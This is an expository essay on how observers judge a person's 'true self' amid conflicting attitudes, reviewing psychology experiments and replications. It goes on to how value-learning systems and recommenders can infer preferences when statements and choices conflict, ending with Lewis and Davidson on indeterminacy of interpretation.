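We also have to ask why we are so sure about Finn. His opposite would be a man who sincerely judges slavery to be wrong but can't bring himself to hide a fugitive, because he has felt since childhood that this would be stealing from a neighbor. If the feeling is deep and fits the rest of his personality, the whole self theory implies that it is more his own than his judgment is. Yet many of us would say that he really values the fugitive's freedom and is too weak to act on it. If we trust Finn's feelings and this man's judgment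 only because we agree with them, our verdicts reflect our own values more than theirs. Psychologists have tested this possibility in experiments on the true self.

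## How do people decide which conflicting attitude is really someone's own?

In psychology, the *true self* is who people ordinarily think someone really is, deep down. Psychologists can study what people believe about true selves without assuming that anyone has one. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied how people recognize someone else's true self, and one of their experiments was about a man whose moral convictions conflicted with his sexual feelings.

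In one version of the story, the man strongly desires to sleep with other men but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is morally wrong. In the other, he feels a strong distaste for anyone who engages in homosexual behavior but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable. Participants read one version and said whether the man's belief was part of his true self.

Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief was part of the man's true self and the condemning belief wasn't, while conservatives tended to say the opposite. As Newman, De Freitas and Knobe point out in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2014), people would have counted the belief as part of his true self in both versions if they identified the true self with reflection, and in neither if they identified it with unreflective feeling.

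Observers, then, tend to assign whichever attitude they think is good to a person's true self, though not always. In *The True Self*, a review of this research, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman report that many participants counted both the second man's distaste and his belief that he had no reason for it as part of his true self. These participants saw him as fundamentally conflicted, which is close to what Schwitzgebel would say about him.

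### People who change

The other two experiments in the 2014 paper were about people who change. In the first, 130 participants read about changes for the better or worse, such as a deadbeat father becoming a loving one or the reverse. They were more likely to say that changes for the better came from the person's true self. In the second, 201 participants read about changes that liberals or conservatives would welcome, and each group was more likely to attribute the changes it favored to the true self. This effect was small, at 0.04 on an effect-size scale from 0 to 1.

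*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated both experiments with 803 Americans. When people had to choose between "true self" and "surface self", the effect of whether a change was good or bad was about half as large as in the original, but still substantial. The political effect was much larger than in the original, at 0.35. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 9, of how much a change was due to the person's true self emerging.

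| Participants | Changes toward liberal values | Changes toward conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The liberal changes included giving up sexism and starting to support the environment, and the conservative ones included becoming religious and becoming patriotic. All four averages are fairly near the middle of the scale, so participants' politics shifted the ratings but did not completely reverse them.

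Lee and Feldman found that people did not see the true self more in good changes than in bad ones in every story. When participants had to choose between the true self and the surface self, they chose the true self more often for a boss who changed for the worse than for one who changed for the better. For a romantic partner, the direction of the change made no clear difference. Participants also chose the true self for half of the eight bad changes. People seem to think that bad behavior can reveal who someone is, but that good behavior usually reveals it better.

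FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Lee and Feldman's study as the only replication of the 2014 paper and records it as successful. But Lee and Feldman left out the experiment about the divided man, partly because it involved religion, which they considered a sensitive subject on which American opinion is changing quickly. Their results are good evidence that people's values affect whose changes look authentic, but less direct evidence about people like Juliet or the dieter, who hold conflicting attitudes at the same time.

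### What Jim values

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe tested the case of a divided person more directly, using a story that Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder had written for an earlier study. In one version, loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, Jim lives in a very racist culture and agrees that he ought to advance the interests of his own race. Sometimes he feels a pull toward racial equality and acts on it, and he wishes he could stop. In the other version, Jim lives in a culture that believes in equality and agrees with it, but he sometimes feels a pull toward discrimination, acts on it, and wishes he could stop.

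Each of the 54 undergraduates in the experiment read one version and rated four statements about the pull on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 9 ("strongly disagree").

| Statement | Pull toward equality | Pull toward discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Jim actually values this, despite his conscious beliefs | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him toward it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him toward it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
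| His beliefs draw him toward it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

Students' ratings of what Jim felt and believed were largely similar across the two versions, but their ratings of what he valued differed, and their ratings of his true self statistically accounted for that difference. Frankfurt, Watson and Lewis would have trouble explaining this pattern, because Jim rejects the pull in both versions. But students only leaned toward saying Jim valued equality in the first version, since 4.41 is just on the agreeing side of the midpoint. The experiment also had so few participants that it could have missed a modest difference in how they understood his beliefs or feelings.

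People also judge weakness of will partly by whether someone does the right thing. John, a professional assassin, decides to quit because killing is wrong, but the next day the money tempts him and he kills someone. In another version, he decides to go on killing, but a feeling that it is wrong sways him and he looks for a peaceful job. He goes against his own decision both times. Each of 139 adults read one of these stories or a similar one about a robber, then rated their agreement that the character was weak-willed on a scale where 9 meant "strongly agree". The average rating was 5.73 when he did the wrong thing and 2.74 when he did the right thing. This suggests that most people wouldn't call Finn weak-willed.

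People's moral views seem to partly influence even their judgments of whether someone is happy. Another 161 adults read about people who felt good almost every day and were highly satisfied with their lives. On average, they rated the happiness of those who lived morally, such as a nurse who helps her patients, at 6.25 out of 7, and that of those who lived immorally, such as a nurse who poisons her patients, at 5.21. Participants were also more likely to think that the immoral characters felt differently about their lives deep down, although nothing in the stories suggested it.

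We can't tell from these correlations alone whether beliefs about the true self produced the other judgments, so in a final experiment the researchers changed those beliefs directly. According to Strohminger and colleagues, telling people that someone had a morally bad true self is the only thing that has eliminated the usual tendency. Even then, people were less ready to see that person's true self as bad than they normally are to see a true self as good when told nothing about it.

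### Misanthropes and other cultures

De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* that even misanthropes believe people are good deep down. They recruited 280 Americans and measured their misanthropy with statements such as "You cannot be too careful in your dealing with people". Participants read six stories about someone who had changed for the better or for the worse. Some predicted whether he would go back to his old ways, and others said how true he was now being to the deepest part of himself. Misanthropy did make a difference to the predictions.

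De Freitas and colleagues also compared the United States with Russia, Singapore and Colombia, where people tend to think of the self more in terms of relationships and less in terms of private inner qualities. The effect was about the same size in all four countries. Strohminger and colleagues mention that even Tibetan Buddhists, who explicitly deny that the self exists, choose moral features over other psychological traits when asked what is most central to a person's essence.

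Unlike most people, those with above-average scores for psychopathy don't treat morality as the most important trait when they judge whether someone is still the same person. This exception supports the general rule, because such people presumably value morality less. A misanthrope, by contrast, can value goodness as much as anyone while expecting to see little of it.

### Why would people think this way?

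These results rule out both the idea that people simply prefer reflective attitudes to impulsive ones and the opposite idea, that they trust feelings over judgments. A motivational explanation is more plausible. Believing that everyone is good underneath may comfort us and help us trust each other.

Strohminger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that motivation is the main cause. People usually judge themselves more favorably than others, but earlier studies found no such difference in how they judge true selves. People also make similar judgments about things they have no obvious wish to think well of. They judge that rock bands, universities and conferences keep more of their identity when they improve than when they get worse. When people are told about a nation with good laws in some regions and bad laws in others, they tend to say that the good laws reflect what the nation really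 is.

This suggests that the belief in a good true self is an instance of *psychological essentialism*, the tendency to think that things have a hidden inner nature, or essence. If people expect essences in general to be good, they will expect a person's essence to be good too, even if they dislike that person.

Newer evidence weakens the first of these reasons. On a scale from 0 to 100, Lee and Feldman's participants rated the goodness of their own true selves at 83 on average and that of other people's at 72. A wish to think well of themselves may therefore play some part, although 72 is still high. The claim that people think of the true self as an essence is also separate from the claim that this is why they think it is good. Christy objects to using a 2019 paper by Christy and colleagues as evidence for the second claim, because its studies didn't ask about morality. The objection appears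 in a reviewer's comment quoted in *Reply to decision letter #372*, part of the published record of the 2025 replication.

Evidence from children is another difficulty for the essentialist explanation. Essentialist thinking appears early in childhood, so if the explanation is right, young children should also believe that true selves are good. Heiphetz (2018) reports that adults, but not children, thought someone would change more by losing a good moral belief than by losing a bad one. For adults, the difference depended on how much they expected each change to affect the person's friendships. This fits another suggestion, that we care about moral traits because our relationships depend on them. But a 2020 study by Jean-Paul Lefebvre and Tobias Krettenauer found that people in all the age groups they tested tended to see the true self as moral. Essentialism explains the widest range of results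 so far, including the ones about nations and rock bands, but it doesn't yet explain why people think the human essence is morally good rather than, say, clever.

### Do the experiments discredit talk of what someone "really" wants?

Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. They argue that it depends on the observer's values and that no evidence seems able to refute it, since people will say that even a miserable and dishonest man is good deep down.

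The argument from values is hard to rebut if we imagine a liberal and a conservative who both know everything about the first man in the 2014 experiment, including what he feels, what he has concluded and how he lives. They still disagree about his true self. Nothing about him explains their disagreement, so someone else who knew all this would learn nothing more about him from either judgment.

A commenter in Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* suggests that there may be a real true self, a moral compass that contributes to a person's sense of meaning in life. We often can't see another person's compass, and people act against their own, as they admit in their deathbed regrets. The most rational guess may then be that the other person's compass resembles ours. That is a reasonable first assumption about a stranger. But a liberal who knows how many people sincerely share the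 man's view of homosexuality has good reason to doubt that his compass is liberal, and a conservative should have similar doubts about the man in the other story.

Knobe had proposed a different reading in 2011, when he wrote about Mark Pierpont. According to Autostraddle's *Philosopher Unsure If The True Self Is Gay*, Pierpont was a prominent figure in the evangelical movement to "cure" homosexuality who knew that his own desire for men had never really gone away. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), Knobe says that the ordinary idea of a true self involves a judgment about "what sorts of lives are really worth living". If so, people who disagree about Pierpont's true self are disagreeing about how he should live, which would explain why their values affect their answers.

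The best argument for this reading is that we use other words the same way without trouble. Two people can agree about every word of a greeting-card verse and still disagree about whether it is real poetry. They are arguing about what makes poetry worth writing, and nobody concludes that the concept of poetry is defective. Talk about the true self can also do some good. Telling a man who has just shouted at his children that this isn't who he really is may encourage him to stop, much as avowing an attitude can commit someone to living up to it. Strohminger and colleagues cite early evidence that people become less biased against members of another group when they think about those people's true selves.

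People don't seem to realize they are making a value judgment when they decide which attitude is someone's own. They tend to describe a change for the better as the discovery of something that was there all along. Researchers could test whether these answers are value judgments by telling participants about the 2014 results and asking whether they want to change their answers. People who meant to say what was good for the man would have no reason to change them, but people who thought they were detecting a fact about him might become less sure.

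We can't use the claim that someone really wants something as independent evidence that he should have it. A friend might say that Pierpont should leave the movement because he really wants to be with men. If the friend believes Pierpont really wants this partly because such a life would be better for him, the argument is circular. The blogger Noah Millman thought that from Pierpont's own perspective, the real Pierpont was "the one in conflict". This answer has the advantage of not taking a side, and both desires are his.

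The experiments also support the suspicion that our verdicts about Finn reflect our own values. But they don't refute the theories of the deep self. For example, we can still try to apply Arpaly and Schroeder's test of whether a desire fits the whole personality to desires we dislike as well as ones we admire.

### Two annotators

Suppose a company pays annotators to read personal messages and label each writer's real preference. Paul writes that he has joined a church group to help him stop dating men, and that he believes this is right. He also writes that he still thinks about his former boyfriend every day and was happiest when they were together. Two annotators, Anna and Mark, read the message carefully. Anna thinks a loving relationship with a man is good, and labels Paul's real preference as being with his former boyfriend. Mark thinks such a relationship is wrong, and labels Paul's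 real preference as living by the teaching of Paul's church.

Hiring more annotators wouldn't solve this. Suppose 70 percent of liberals and 30 percent of conservatives would choose Anna's label. A team of 80 liberals and 20 conservatives would choose it by 62 to 38, and a team with the opposite makeup would reject it by the same margin. Each team's majority label would look like a fact about Paul, but the labels would differ only because the company had hired different people.

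The company could do better by asking annotators more specific questions about what Paul says he believes, what he misses, and what he has done so far. The students who read about Jim gave similar answers about his feelings and beliefs even when they disagreed about his true self. But the story stated his feelings and beliefs outright, and a real message would leave more room for interpretation. Annotators could separately say which life they think would be better for Paul, and the company could record that as their opinion instead of his preference.

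## How can preferences be learned when statements and choices conflict?

Even if annotators record what Paul says separately from what he does, someone still has to decide how much each should count. Engineers face this problem when they build a *value learner*, a system that infers what people value from evidence such as their words and choices, and acts on what it infers. For example, a service that recommends videos can use *stated preferences*, which people report in words, and *revealed preferences*, which an observer infers from their choices. When the two conflict, the service needs a theory of how people's words and choices depend on what they value.

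### Noisily rational choice

Researchers usually represent what someone values as a *reward function*, which gives each possible outcome a number. Outcomes she prefers get higher numbers. If people always chose the option with the highest reward, a system could work backward from their choices, but one slip of the finger would mislead it. Most methods therefore assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones:

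probability of an option = exp(β × its reward) / (the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options)

The number β reflects how reliably someone picks what she prefers. If β is 0, she chooses at random. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, she picks the better one about 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and about 95 percent of the time when β is 3.

Psychologists and economists have long used this rule for ordinary choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply it to almost anything a person does around a robot. The robot interprets an action by comparing it with the other actions the person could have taken and how it would have responded to each. If she pushes its arm away from a vase, it compares the resulting movement with those that pushes in other directions would have produced, and infers that she prefers the movement she caused. If she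 switches the robot off, it should infer that she prefers stopping to whatever it was about to do.

Words work the same way. A robot that hears "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But someone who wanted that would probably have said "Stand still", so the robot should infer that the speaker wants it to go around the water.

If a system models every signal as a noisy choice, it can combine the signals by multiplying their probabilities. Each kind of signal can have its own β, so the system can give more weight to a considered answer than to a hasty click. Multiplying assumes that the signals are independent given the person's values, which can easily be false. If someone praises documentaries in a survey, on her profile and to her friends because she wants to seem serious, a system that treats these statements as independent will count the same motive three times.

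### Documentaries or clips?

Suppose Rosa tells a video service that she prefers documentaries to short clips. Before she says this, the service assigns equal probability to either preference, and it treats statements like hers as right 90 percent of the time. She then chooses between a documentary and a clip ten times and picks the clip eight times. We assume that the reward for her preferred kind of video is 1 higher than for the other kind, and that β is 1.

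If Rosa is noisily rational, she is about 2.72 times as likely to pick a clip when she prefers clips as when she prefers documentaries, and the reverse is true for picking a documentary. Her two documentary choices cancel two of her eight clip choices. The remaining six favor clips by 2.72 to the sixth power, or about 403 to 1. Her statement favors documentaries by 9 to 1, so the combined odds that she prefers clips are 403 to 9, or about 45 to 1, which is a probability of 0.98.

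Jeon and colleagues' framework treats her statement as a choice too, between saying "documentaries" and saying "clips". A reliability of 90 percent corresponds to a β of about 2.2, so the service gives her statement more weight than any one of her choices, but it has ten choices to weigh against that one statement.

Now suppose that impulse makes Rosa pick clips 80 percent of the time, whatever she values. Her choices are then equally likely under either preference, so the service can't learn her preference from them. Based on her statement alone, the probability that she prefers documentaries is 0.90.

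The service may not know which of these models is right. If it gives them even odds, it has four possibilities to compare:

| How Rosa chooses | What she prefers | Probability of her statement | Probability of her ten choices, in order | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | Clips | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.081 |
| Noisily rational | Documentaries | 0.90 | 0.000015 | 0.002 |
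| On impulse | Clips | 0.10 | 0.0067 | 0.092 |
| On impulse | Documentaries | 0.90 | 0.0067 | 0.826 |

Adding the two rows for documentaries gives about 0.83. The impulse model does well because it can explain both what Rosa says and what she chooses. If Rosa is noisily rational, she has either misdescribed her own taste or picked the wrong video eight times out of ten.

So the same evidence supports clips at 0.98 or documentaries at 0.90, depending on how the service models the relation between Rosa's choices and what she values. Under the noisily rational model, the result also depends on β. If β were about 0.37 instead of 1, her choices and her statement would balance.

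Watching Rosa for longer may not reveal which she prefers. If β were about 1.39, a noisily rational person who preferred clips would pick them 80 percent of the time, the same rate the impulse model predicts. If Rosa kept choosing clips at that rate, the probability that she prefers documentaries would settle at about 0.82, and a thousand more choices would hardly change it.

### Can behavior separate preferences from irrationality?

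Rosa's case is an example of a general problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents her preferences, and a *planner*, which is everything that turns those preferences into actions, such as her reasoning, biases and habits. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

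Even this isn't enough, because for any pattern of behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two. One such planner produces that behavior regardless of the reward function, as the impulse model of Rosa does.

A natural reply is that we should prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when many theories fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations of a person's behavior are absurd:

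- She values nothing, and just behaves as she does.
- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- She values the opposite of what she does at each moment, and always chooses the worst option.

These explanations need little more than a description of her behavior. A realistic one would also have to include how much each of her biases affects her. For instance, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of a participant's preferences would have to include how much of her offer for the chocolate was due to the digits.

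We also can't use simplicity to tell a realistic explanation of someone's behavior from one that reverses all her preferences. If we also reverse how she acts on those preferences, her behavior is exactly the same, and the program needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, as long as the programming language is reasonable. They argue informally, but don't prove, that every realistic explanation is more complicated, partly on the grounds that thousands of years of thinking about human rationality haven't produced a simple way to infer people's preferences.

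Speaking is a kind of behavior, so the theorem still applies when we ask people what they want. A complete record of Rosa's behavior already includes her statement. Her statement helps the service only because the service assumes that people are usually right about their own preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this *normative assumptions*. These assumptions concern what people value or what counts as rational, and we can't get them from observation alone. People must share many of them, because we often agree about what someone else wants. But we don't share all of them, as when Anna and Mark labeled Paul's message differently.

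### Ways around the theorem

One possibility is to examine the person's reasoning. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob has a better hand only if he holds a pair of tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If we could see that she was calculating probabilities from the cards, we would know that she wanted the money.

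But we would first have to know which processes in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's behavior. Representationalists have more reason than Schwitzgebel to expect that we could find this out.

Another possibility is to learn how people are irrational. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) accepts the theorem, but holds that we could work out a person's preferences if we knew both her behavior and her irrationality. This can be true only if her preferences affect what she does. If impulse alone determines which videos Rosa picks, we could understand the impulse perfectly and still not know what she prefers.

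*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that irrationality can sometimes make preferences easier to infer, because short-sighted people may behave in more varied ways depending on what they want. Suppose two hikers want to reach a summit before dark, and only one of them loves blackberries. If both plan well, they will walk past the blackberry bushes, and we won't learn which of them loves blackberries. If both are short-sighted, the one who loves blackberries will stop to eat. But an observer who thought that hiker was rational would wrongly conclude that he cared more about blackberries than about reaching the summit.

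The theorem also allows modest assumptions, such as that people choose better when they have time to think. If Rosa picked documentaries whenever she planned her evening in advance, this assumption would favor her statement over her usual choices. Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful that a few such assumptions would let a system learn the rest from data.

Even this assumption depends on one side of the dispute over the deep self. It works for the dieter, but it would give the wrong answer for Huckleberry Finn, who judges that he should turn Jim in but doesn't. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of how people choose may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

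### Chips and salad

At a party, you eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking about it. The host might conclude that you love chips and refill the bowl, while you are hoping he will move it out of reach. If you had eaten salad instead, he could safely refill the bowl. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to explain how an online platform could make its users worse off even while trying to please them.

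Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having two parts. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the post or video in front of it. *System 2* thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. After each item, there is a probability *p* that system 1 will go straight on to the next one. They call this probability the content's "moreishness". Otherwise, system 2 can decide to leave.

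There is also a probability *q* after each item that system 2 is still interested. While it is, each item is worth *v* to it on average. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On average, she watches 1/(1 − *q*) items that she wants to watch, and then another *p*/(1 − *p*) after she would have liked to stop. This gives two formulas:

average number of items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

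average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

She stays away if the average benefit would be negative. Using the invented values *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items watched per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
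| 0.95 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

A platform that measured only how much she watched would count every increase in moreishness up to 0.9 as an improvement. Past that point she would suddenly quit, as heavy users of social media are often said to do. In this kind of case, the level of moreishness that keeps her watching longest gives her no benefit.

Longer visits can also be a good sign. If *p* were 0 and better content raised *q* to about 0.93, she would again watch 14 items, but her benefit would be 28 instead of 1. The platform couldn't distinguish these two situations by the length of her visits. It also shouldn't avoid everything moreish, since videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. And a long series of instructional videos can waste people's time without appealing to impulse, if one short video would have been enough.

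Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which situation a platform is in. The platform could ask people after each visit how satisfied they are, and check whether longer visits go with more satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop watching. This takes far fewer answers than ranking every video by survey would.

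Kleinberg and colleagues openly base the model on the normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the person's actual preferences. This is reasonable for chips, but less clearly so for someone who thinks she ought to spend her evenings on documentaries and yet has a wonderful time watching clips with her sister. The model does not allow for the possibility that system 1's preferences reflect what is good for her.

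Besbes and Kanoria (2024) also find in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* that a platform that maximizes *engagement* (clicks, viewing time and similar behavior) can benefit its users much less than it could. In their model, a platform that begins by recommending a mix of popular and niche items does much better for its users, without measuring how much they benefit.

### Evidence from Twitter and Facebook

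In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared these two kinds of preference on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets selected by Twitter's ranking algorithm and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting engagement, such as whether someone would reply to a tweet or linger on it. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

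The table gives the main differences between the algorithm's tweets and the latest tweets, in standard deviations. A positive number means the algorithm's tweets scored higher.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | 0.47 |
| Anger that readers felt | 0.27 |
| Happiness that readers felt | 0.12 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | 0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
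| Readers wanted to see tweets like this (all tweets) | 0.06 |
| Readers wanted to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. When asked, though, they only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, and they liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen without it. The slight preference for its tweets overall suggests that engagement is still some evidence of what people want.

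Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that person had rated. These tweets were less angry than those in Twitter's feed and left readers happier. The simulated feed was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility toward the reader's own side but about the same amount toward the other side. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

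This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the new feed. Twitter's algorithm had also selected about half of the tweets in the pool. People might have wanted to see polite tweets from the other side if there had been more to choose from.

Quick choices can also teach an algorithm a prejudice that people disavow. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) start from the finding that snap decisions are usually more prejudiced than slow ones. They compared Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which learned from people's usually automatic reactions to friends' posts, with its People You May Know algorithm, which learned from people's more deliberate choices of friends. They found that News Feed was less likely to show white users posts from their Black friends and Muslim users posts from their Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in People You May Know.

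The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone can't show that automatic behavior caused the bias. But according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, users reported acting more automatically when they scrolled through posts. Princeton CITP's *Human Bias and Social Algorithms* also describes a randomized laboratory experiment by the same researchers, in which more automatic behavior produced more biased algorithms.

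An algorithm that learned from Juliet's quick reactions would presumably learn her implicit bias too, whatever kind of state that bias is. It would do better to learn from her considered opinions. But the Twitter results suggest that learning from considered opinions doesn't reduce every bias. Agan and colleagues found that asking people what they wanted reduced an algorithm's tendency to show them people from their own racial or religious group, but Milli and colleagues found that it could increase the share of political tweets from their own side. This may be because people endorse their partisanship on reflection, while most don't endorse racial bias.

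Both studies describe algorithms from several years ago, and the platforms may rank posts differently now, but the underlying problem is more general. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out that designers often use an algorithm to predict one thing while hoping to learn another, as when they use a recommender to predict clicks, hoping to learn what people prefer.

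### What's wrong with asking?

Stated preferences have faults too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that people also tend to report ideals or whatever sounds good, then applies the distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models.

This second fault could change the result for Rosa. The service assumed that people who prefer clips say so 90 percent of the time. Suppose instead that 60 percent of them claim to prefer documentaries because it sounds more intelligent. Her statement would then favor documentaries by only 90 to 60. Even if the service ignored her choices, the probability that she prefers documentaries would be 0.60 instead of 0.90.

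People also leave out some of their interests when they list them. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 users of a news service had listed with what they clicked on. For 77 percent of them, the category they clicked on most was one they had listed. But the full set of listed categories matched the most-clicked ones poorly, with an average score of 0.23 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Someone who lists politics and science may also read about football during the World Cup. Her profile is accurate but incomplete, and a service that relied on it alone would miss much of what she reads.

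What people say they want in a feed may differ from what they put in it. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximizing feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement did not reflect this. They also said they wanted to see a range of political views, yet their feeds contained about as much content from the other political side as the engagement-maximizing feed did. That result is more reassuring than the one from Twitter. The study also shows that "stated preference" can mean either what people say they want or the feed they arrange.

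People may be better at judging particular cases. The film site MovieLens asked users to predict how they would rate a film they hadn't seen, and *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that they predicted their own ratings better than recommender systems did. But ratings are also statements, so this partly compares what people say at one time with what they say later. Earlier research found that showing people a predicted rating pulls their actual rating toward it, and their own predictions might do the same. Someone who expects to love a documentary may give it five stars even if she never chooses to watch another.

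### Combining the two

Since each signal has different faults, several methods use one to correct the other. Milli and colleagues mention two earlier examples. One uses passive behavior, such as lingering on a post, only as far as it helps predict what people say they want. The other tracks when people return to a platform, on the theory that returning reflects a more considered preference than staying does. Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports this idea because, in it, system 2 decides whether to visit.

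More recent methods let people say more about what they value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) has users give weights to values such as achievement and humility, then reorders their feeds to match. The system only reorders posts that the platform's engagement algorithm has already selected, so the resulting feed depends on both engagement and stated values. A user's values may also be a poor guide to what she wants to see. Someone who values achievement, for example, may not want to read about other people's promotions at the end of the day.

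*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviews users instead. Participants usually added new preferences during the interview and approved the result, so the interview seems to have brought out things they hadn't thought to write down. But some complained that their feeds emphasized the wrong preferences. A person with one strong preference and nine weak ones can be worse off with a list of all ten than with a short note that mentions only the strong one. The researchers later added a step in which users rank their preferences by importance. Behavior could also help with the ranking, since what people give up for something is some evidence of how much they care about it.

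*Compass* (2026) lets people reflect on their feeds while using them, say what they want to see more of or avoid, and attach examples. This should reduce the problem of asking people about their tastes in the abstract. But the trial compared only eight people who used Compass with seven who used another system, so it could reliably detect only large differences.

*Behavior Latticing* (2026) tries to infer the motives behind each person's behavior. It criticizes systems that pursue the same fixed goal for everyone, such as "empowerment". That criticism is fair, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies directly to the paper's own method, because many motives will fit the same behavior. The system could propose a motive and ask the user whether it is right, but she might agree because it is flattering.

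The service could try to find out why Rosa's words and choices conflict. It could invite her on Sunday to line up videos for the week, then ask her after each evening whether she was glad she had watched what she did. Suppose she lines up documentaries but watches clips instead. If she regrets it, impulse is the more likely explanation. If she is happy with the clips, her original statement was probably more of an ideal than a preference. If her answer changes every time the service asks in a different way, she may have no settled preference for it to learn.

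## What should a value learner do if no fact settles what someone values?

If Rosa's answer changes every time the service rewords its question, she may have a preference between documentaries and clips that the service hasn't identified. Or she may have no definite preference. In that case her preference is *indeterminate*, meaning that no fact settles it.

More data can help when a service is merely ignorant of what Rosa values, as when her planned evenings reveal a preference that her usual choices hide. But if what she values is indeterminate, even a service that knew everything she does, says and feels would find no answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar claim about language. He thought that a speaker's words have no single correct meaning, not just that their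 meaning is hard to find out.

The difference between ignorance and indeterminacy matters for how a system uses probabilities. If Rosa has a definite preference that the service hasn't identified, a probability of 0.6 that she prefers documentaries is the chance that guessing documentaries is correct. If her preference is indeterminate, no fact makes that guess correct or incorrect. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves both possibilities open, because people might have definite preferences that their behavior doesn't reveal.

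### Can two readings fit one person equally well?

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles that make him up. Lewis isn't asking how we could find out what Karl believes, wants and means. He is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?" His answer is that a correct interpretation of Karl is one that fits six principles of common sense. Three of them are mainly about language. The other three are:

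- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires what we think he ought to, with allowances for his evidence and upbringing.
- *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Manifestation*: Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say. Lewis thought that a similar principle should cover desires, but he didn't see quite how to state it.

These principles can conflict when someone is divided. Lena, for example, is a historian who sincerely says that her family matters more to her than her research, but she mostly lives as though her research mattered more. Rationalization favors the reading that she values research more, while a manifestation principle for desires would favor her family. Lewis accepts that when no interpretation fits every principle perfectly, there may be many ways to strike a balance. He calls this "indeterminacy of compromise",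 and one of his examples is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he denies that two interpretations of a person could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he says, it would only show that we hadn't found all the principles yet.

Charity can also lead two interpreters to different conclusions, because each relies on their own view of what Karl ought to want. (Lewis asks whether it would be better to rely on a view we don't hold.) The annotators Anna and Mark could both interpret Paul's message charitably in this sense and still label it differently.

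Donald Davidson thought that several interpretations could fit the same person, but he considered this harmless. We can describe the same temperature as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't real.

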